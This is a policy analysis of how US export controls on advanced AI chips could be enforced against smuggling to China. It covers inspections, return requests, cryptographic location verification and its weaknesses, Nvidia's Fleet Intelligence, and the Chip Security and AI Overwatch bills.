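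Enforcement is more feasible than these ratios make it look. Two buyers, Megaspeed and Supermicro's Company-1, account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. If smuggling is that concentrated, a small team scrutinizing a few dozen large buyers could reduce it substantially. Limited funding also doesn't explain every delay. BIS took more than two years to blacklist Megaspeed after first suspecting it, even though adding a company to a list costs little.

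### What the existing checks can detect

Licence review lets BIS refuse a doubtful buyer or ask for more evidence before the chips leave, which is the best time to stop them. But it doesn't cover shipments for which nobody applied for a licence, such as the relabelled chips that the Texas group allegedly exported as generic computer parts. The November 2026 licence rule for five more countries brings many more buyers under review and gives BIS's reviewers more work.

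Suppliers do their own checks, mostly by collecting documents that show the customer's name, address, date of incorporation, affiliations and accounts. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to also trace the owners and directors and check them in commercial databases. That should expose a crude front, such as the Florida property company that allegedly bought A100s. It would have been less useful against Megaspeed, whose owner on paper was a Singaporean. Sellers also can't use these checks to find out what happens to the chips after delivery.

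Suppliers also profit from the sales they are supposed to question. McGuire thinks the Megaspeed affair shows the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. Huang told senators he could not be held accountable for the companies his customers sold chips to. The law's knowledge standard largely supports him, so Nvidia's checks alone can't cover a chip that passes through several resellers.

In an end-use check, an officer visits after delivery and compares the serial numbers on the machines with official records. The records are often inadequate, because export filings show BIS the total shipped to a buyer over time, not what the buyer should have on the day of the visit, and the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. BIS requires those logs, with reports twice a year, only from data centres in a special approval programme.

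The dummy servers in the Supermicro case show that replicas can also fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to get the names of the company's representatives in advance, test whether the machines work and look for signs that someone has moved the labels. Better still, an inspector can switch a chip on and verify its identity using a built-in cryptographic key, which a replica doesn't have.

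Even a perfect inspection covers only the sites inspectors know about. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq in the 1980s relied heavily on visits to particular facilities, which contributed to their failure to detect a secret weapons programme. A smuggler could likewise show inspectors a data centre that follows the rules and keep smuggled chips at a site they don't know about.

Whistleblowers can reveal who gave the orders and what they knew, which investigators cannot learn from serial numbers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, and CNAS has recommended rewards for reporting chip smuggling. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a deal, so a tenth of the maximum fine on $510 million worth of servers would be about $100 million. A reward that large might persuade many warehouse managers to come forward. But the government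 would have to collect the fine first, and a shell company in Malaysia may have no assets. Rewards would work best inside large firms with assets in the United States.

Prosecutors usually bring charges after the chips have gone. Prosecution can still deter other smugglers, and the threat of prison probably deters them more than the threat of confiscation. A smuggler who bought B300 servers for $550,000 each and sold them in China for $1 million each could lose 45% of them and still break even, before paying for transport and brokers. Customs officers are unlikely to seize close to that share. It is harder for profits to make up for a ten-year sentence, at least for a smuggler whom American agents can reach.

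### Ten ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald rated ten methods that they think BIS, exporters or private auditors could introduce within about a year. They based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. A "high" rating means the method would be hard to evade even for a well-funded buyer linked to a state.

| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Low | Forged papers |
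| On-site inspections | High | Cost, staged equipment |
| Video inspections with fixed cameras | Medium | Faked video |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Faked video |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Needs a register of who owns each chip |
| Location checks based on reply time | High | Blind while chips are in transit or storage |
| Deeper customer checks | Medium | Gaps in ownership data |
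| Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Exporters may leave out awkward customers |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Fronts with a plausible business |
| Audits of the compute that cloud companies supply | Medium | Customers can split work between providers |

The return request is the least familiar of these and perhaps the most useful. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were in China would need some luck to get them back in time.

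A small random sample can detect a large diversion. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs had really left, the chance of picking ten chips at random and finding all ten present would have been (86/136)^10, or about 1%. Smaller diversions are harder to detect. If an owner had diverted 5% of its chips, BIS would need to ask for a random sample of 59 to have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was missing.

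Unlike a location check, physical inspection works on chips that are still in boxes. It needs a central register of chips and their owners, which doesn't exist, and embassy staff who can recognise a chip with a swapped serial number. The researchers suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They expect little disruption for owners, because one American computing centre already replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100s and H100s each year. Removing a chip from a liquid-cooled Blackwell rack may be more disruptive.

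Because BIS is short of staff, most of the ten methods rely on companies or on private auditors whom BIS would accredit, though no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor who wants to be rehired might go easy on the company, and prosecutors say one of the Supermicro defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors to companies itself.

The paper appeared before BIS restricted remote access, which makes the last method in the table more relevant than it was in September. The auditor would work out how much computing each customer had used from the cloud company's allocation logs and bills:

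compute used = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

The November rule limits the capacity a data centre provides rather than the work a customer does over time, so BIS would mainly need to know the number and type of chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs with one another, as banks do to detect fraud, to catch customers who spread their work over several providers.

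### How a chip can prove where it is

Export controls assume that somebody can verify who is using a product after the sale, but the controls themselves provide no means of doing so, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out. Location verification is one of the main proposals for filling that gap. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses its cost and its value for enforcement. A check works like this:

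1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that never leaves it, and keeps a matching public key.
2. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and uses the public key to confirm that the right chip signed. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
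5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance. Several servers can repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of their circles.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the request, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. It is probably much closer, since cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

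A server in Singapore could test whether a chip is just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, by timing its reply, which should take only a millisecond or two. If the chip were actually in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds, and the owner couldn't shorten it with better software.

CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two warehouses in the same city.

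The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The highest annual estimate is about the price of a dozen B300 servers on China's grey market. Engineers have already built a rough version for the H100.

### How a smuggler could beat the check

Delaying the reply can only make a chip seem farther away, so it can't make a chip in Shenzhen pass for one in Johor. But a delay can make the result ambiguous if legally held chips on poor networks often reply slowly, because a smuggler can then blame the network too.

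Making a chip seem nearer is harder but possible. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours, so a system calibrated to its normal speed would draw smaller circles than the 200-kilometre figure allows. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could then use spare private fibre to return a signal faster than the system expects. Designers can avoid this by calculating distances from the speed of light in fibre and accepting larger circles.

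Larger circles of possible locations are a problem only where servers are sparse. If a chip replies to a server in Hanoi within 1 millisecond, it must be in Vietnam, but a 10-millisecond reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen, roughly 850 kilometres away. Servers are therefore needed most in places close to China.

Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use a computer in Johor to answer for a chip in China, and someone who took over a landmark server could report false times. Ansari argues that such hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, and that a reasonable standard is for tampering to leave evidence, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This seems right for smuggling, because a well-funded laboratory may be able to break into one chip, but a broker with 2,000 of them needs a method that works every time.

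The biggest limitation of location checks is that they can't locate a chip that never connects to a landmark server. The check alone wouldn't show whether the chip was broken, sitting in a warehouse or running in Inner Mongolia. BIS would need a rule for such cases, for example barring the owner from getting more chips until an inspector has seen the missing ones. Without a rule like that, location checks would mainly confirm the location of chips that nobody was hiding.

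For the same reason, the checks can do little about chips already in China. A software update can add the function to some chips sold earlier, but only if the owner installs it, and a buyer in Shenzhen has good reason not to.

Timing a chip's reply reveals where the chip is but not what it is computing. Customers may still dislike an American-run channel into their servers, particularly if they can't inspect the code. China has already used this worry against Nvidia. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and cited American proposals to put tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the complaint may not have been entirely about security. But a buyer in the Gulf or India could reasonably have the same worry.

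### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would expand its programmes for complying with export controls. Its chief executive was due to appear before Congress the next day, as ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026) noted.

The main change is that Nvidia now requires "neoclouds" based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free software for monitoring GPUs. Martin (2026) also reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company was creating a team for national security and global intelligence. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses server data and reply times to assess whether chips are at authorised sites, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Megaspeed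 alone had imported more GPUs than that.

*Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia will also send people to inspect sites. The company's board has set up a standing committee to oversee export compliance. But Voltgrid News found that Nvidia had given no start date for the software requirement.

Nvidia has leverage over a cloud company that wants its support and its next generation of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies there must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. Megaspeed became an official partner four days after it changed owners, so a stricter entry test is a sensible reform.

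The leverage is weaker over a firm that plans to resell its servers and disappear. The announced requirement applies to neoclouds, so a smuggler could pose as another kind of buyer. Company-1 allegedly said it wanted the servers for its own use. Nvidia also both runs the tool and sells the chips, which is the problem McGuire identified with supplier checks. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the programme unless Nvidia tells BIS about chips that send no data or are in the wrong place, including chips sold to its best customers.

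### The Chip Security Act

As of 5 December 2026, Congress was still considering two bills that bear directly on chip sales and smuggling. Both were due to go into the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the two versions of the defence bill that existed in October, one passed by the full House and one by the Senate Armed Services Committee.

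Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the defense bill on 3 December, which Politico called significant (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Faisal expected the text within days. McGuire thinks Congress will probably pass both measures by the end of the year, along with the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

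The Chip Security Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Pinging a chip is one way to comply, but the committee's text also allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories". One mechanism is enough, and Commerce chooses which, as Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The act might therefore bring in the timed replies described above, or little more than paperwork.

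Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could hide any violations first. The objection is fair, given how the Supermicro defendants allegedly prepared for a visit. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. If the act passes in December 2026, Commerce could wait until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement, and chips sold before then might never have the function.

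The industry objects that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes "infeasible" hard to defend, but "untested" is still fair because nobody has published a trial against people who were trying to cheat.

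A better argument against the act is that it could scare off lawful customers who distrust American monitoring, while smugglers avoid that monitoring by keeping their chips offline. Whether this argument holds depends on what Commerce does about chips that don't report. If failing to report has consequences, the act would give inspectors a list of places to visit, which they badly need.

### The AI Overwatch Act

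The AI Overwatch Act covers licensed sales. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's defence bill in July. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Faisal says it would also target Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.

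BIS already reviews licence applications for Blackwells with a presumption of denial, so the ban would change little at first. It is meant to stop this president or the next from changing the policy, as Trump did with the H200, and McGuire supports it for that reason. The 30-day window would also let Congress see who was buying the chips before they left, which it has usually been unable to find out.

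Mills reported in September that Nvidia and AMD had lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions (*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). By December, Banks was asking Huang, with some irritation, "now you're saying you're for it?" Beijing called the planned curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

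The main arguments against the act are that it gives business to Huawei and takes away something the president could trade in negotiations. It also does nothing to catch smugglers. Ruling out legal Blackwell sales to China for 18 months would reassure them that their stock won't suddenly lose value. This drawback is probably small, since few buyers in China can have been counting on a licence.

### Fewer chips or different routes

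There is some evidence that enforcement reroutes the trade, as Hwang expects, but it comes from single companies and says little about the total.

Megaspeed is the clearest example of a determined buyer getting around Nvidia. It kept receiving Nvidia chips from other sellers after Nvidia blocked it in June 2025, though this does not show that the chips went to China. Zheng's group also allegedly tried a second large order after a compliance check stopped the first. That order failed too, so the checks may have stopped those chips without deterring the group.

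Buyers also stock up before new rules take effect, as Megaspeed seems to have done ahead of the permit system planned for May 2025. A fall in imports afterwards can look like successful enforcement when customers have just bought early.

Moonshot's abandoned deal in Indonesia is good evidence that a rule can stop a rental, but weak evidence that one can stop smugglers, who have already decided to break the law. Moonshot may also meet some of its demand through the grey market.

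Almost no before-and-after figures exist for smuggling itself. The main estimates stop at the end of 2025, before the Supermicro arrests and the new licence rule. Epoch AI's median estimate rose from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, but most of the large American cases became public only at the end of that period or later, too late to deter shipments already made.

Prices don't show whether enforcement can reduce smuggling, either. A B300 server cost nearly twice the American list price in June 2026, three months after the Supermicro charges. Without the same server's February price, it is impossible to say how much of that premium the arrests caused. Chinese demand for computing power was also growing very fast, which would have raised prices anyway.

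A high price is compatible with both sides' predictions. If enforcement doubled the price and buyers bought 29% fewer chips as a result, they would still spend 41% more in total, and the smugglers' business would grow. If they bought half as many chips, total spending would stay the same. The outcome depends on how strongly Chinese buyers respond to price, which nobody has measured.

Better evidence would compare several things before and after a crackdown:

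| What to measure | If fewer chips reach China | If only the route changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese price of one model, compared with its US price | Rises and stays high | Rises slightly, to cover the new route |
| Unexplained chip imports in the targeted country | Fall | Fall |
| Unexplained chip imports in other countries | Change little | Rise by a similar amount |
| Newest chips on sale in China | Become scarce | Stay available |

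The evidence in the second row fits both outcomes, yet officials are most likely to cite it. The other rows are also ambiguous. New data centres could explain a rise in another country's imports, dealers who have stopped advertising may still be selling to regular customers, and growth in demand affects prices regardless of enforcement.

The five-country licence rule is the best test so far, because it started on a known date and left out some plausible alternative routes, such as Vietnam and India, where C4ADS has already traced restricted chips. If chip imports to the countries it left out jump in 2027 by more than their new data centres can use, while B300s stay easy to buy in Shenzhen, smugglers have probably changed routes. If those imports stay flat and the B300's price keeps rising faster in China than in the US, enforcement is probably keeping chips out.
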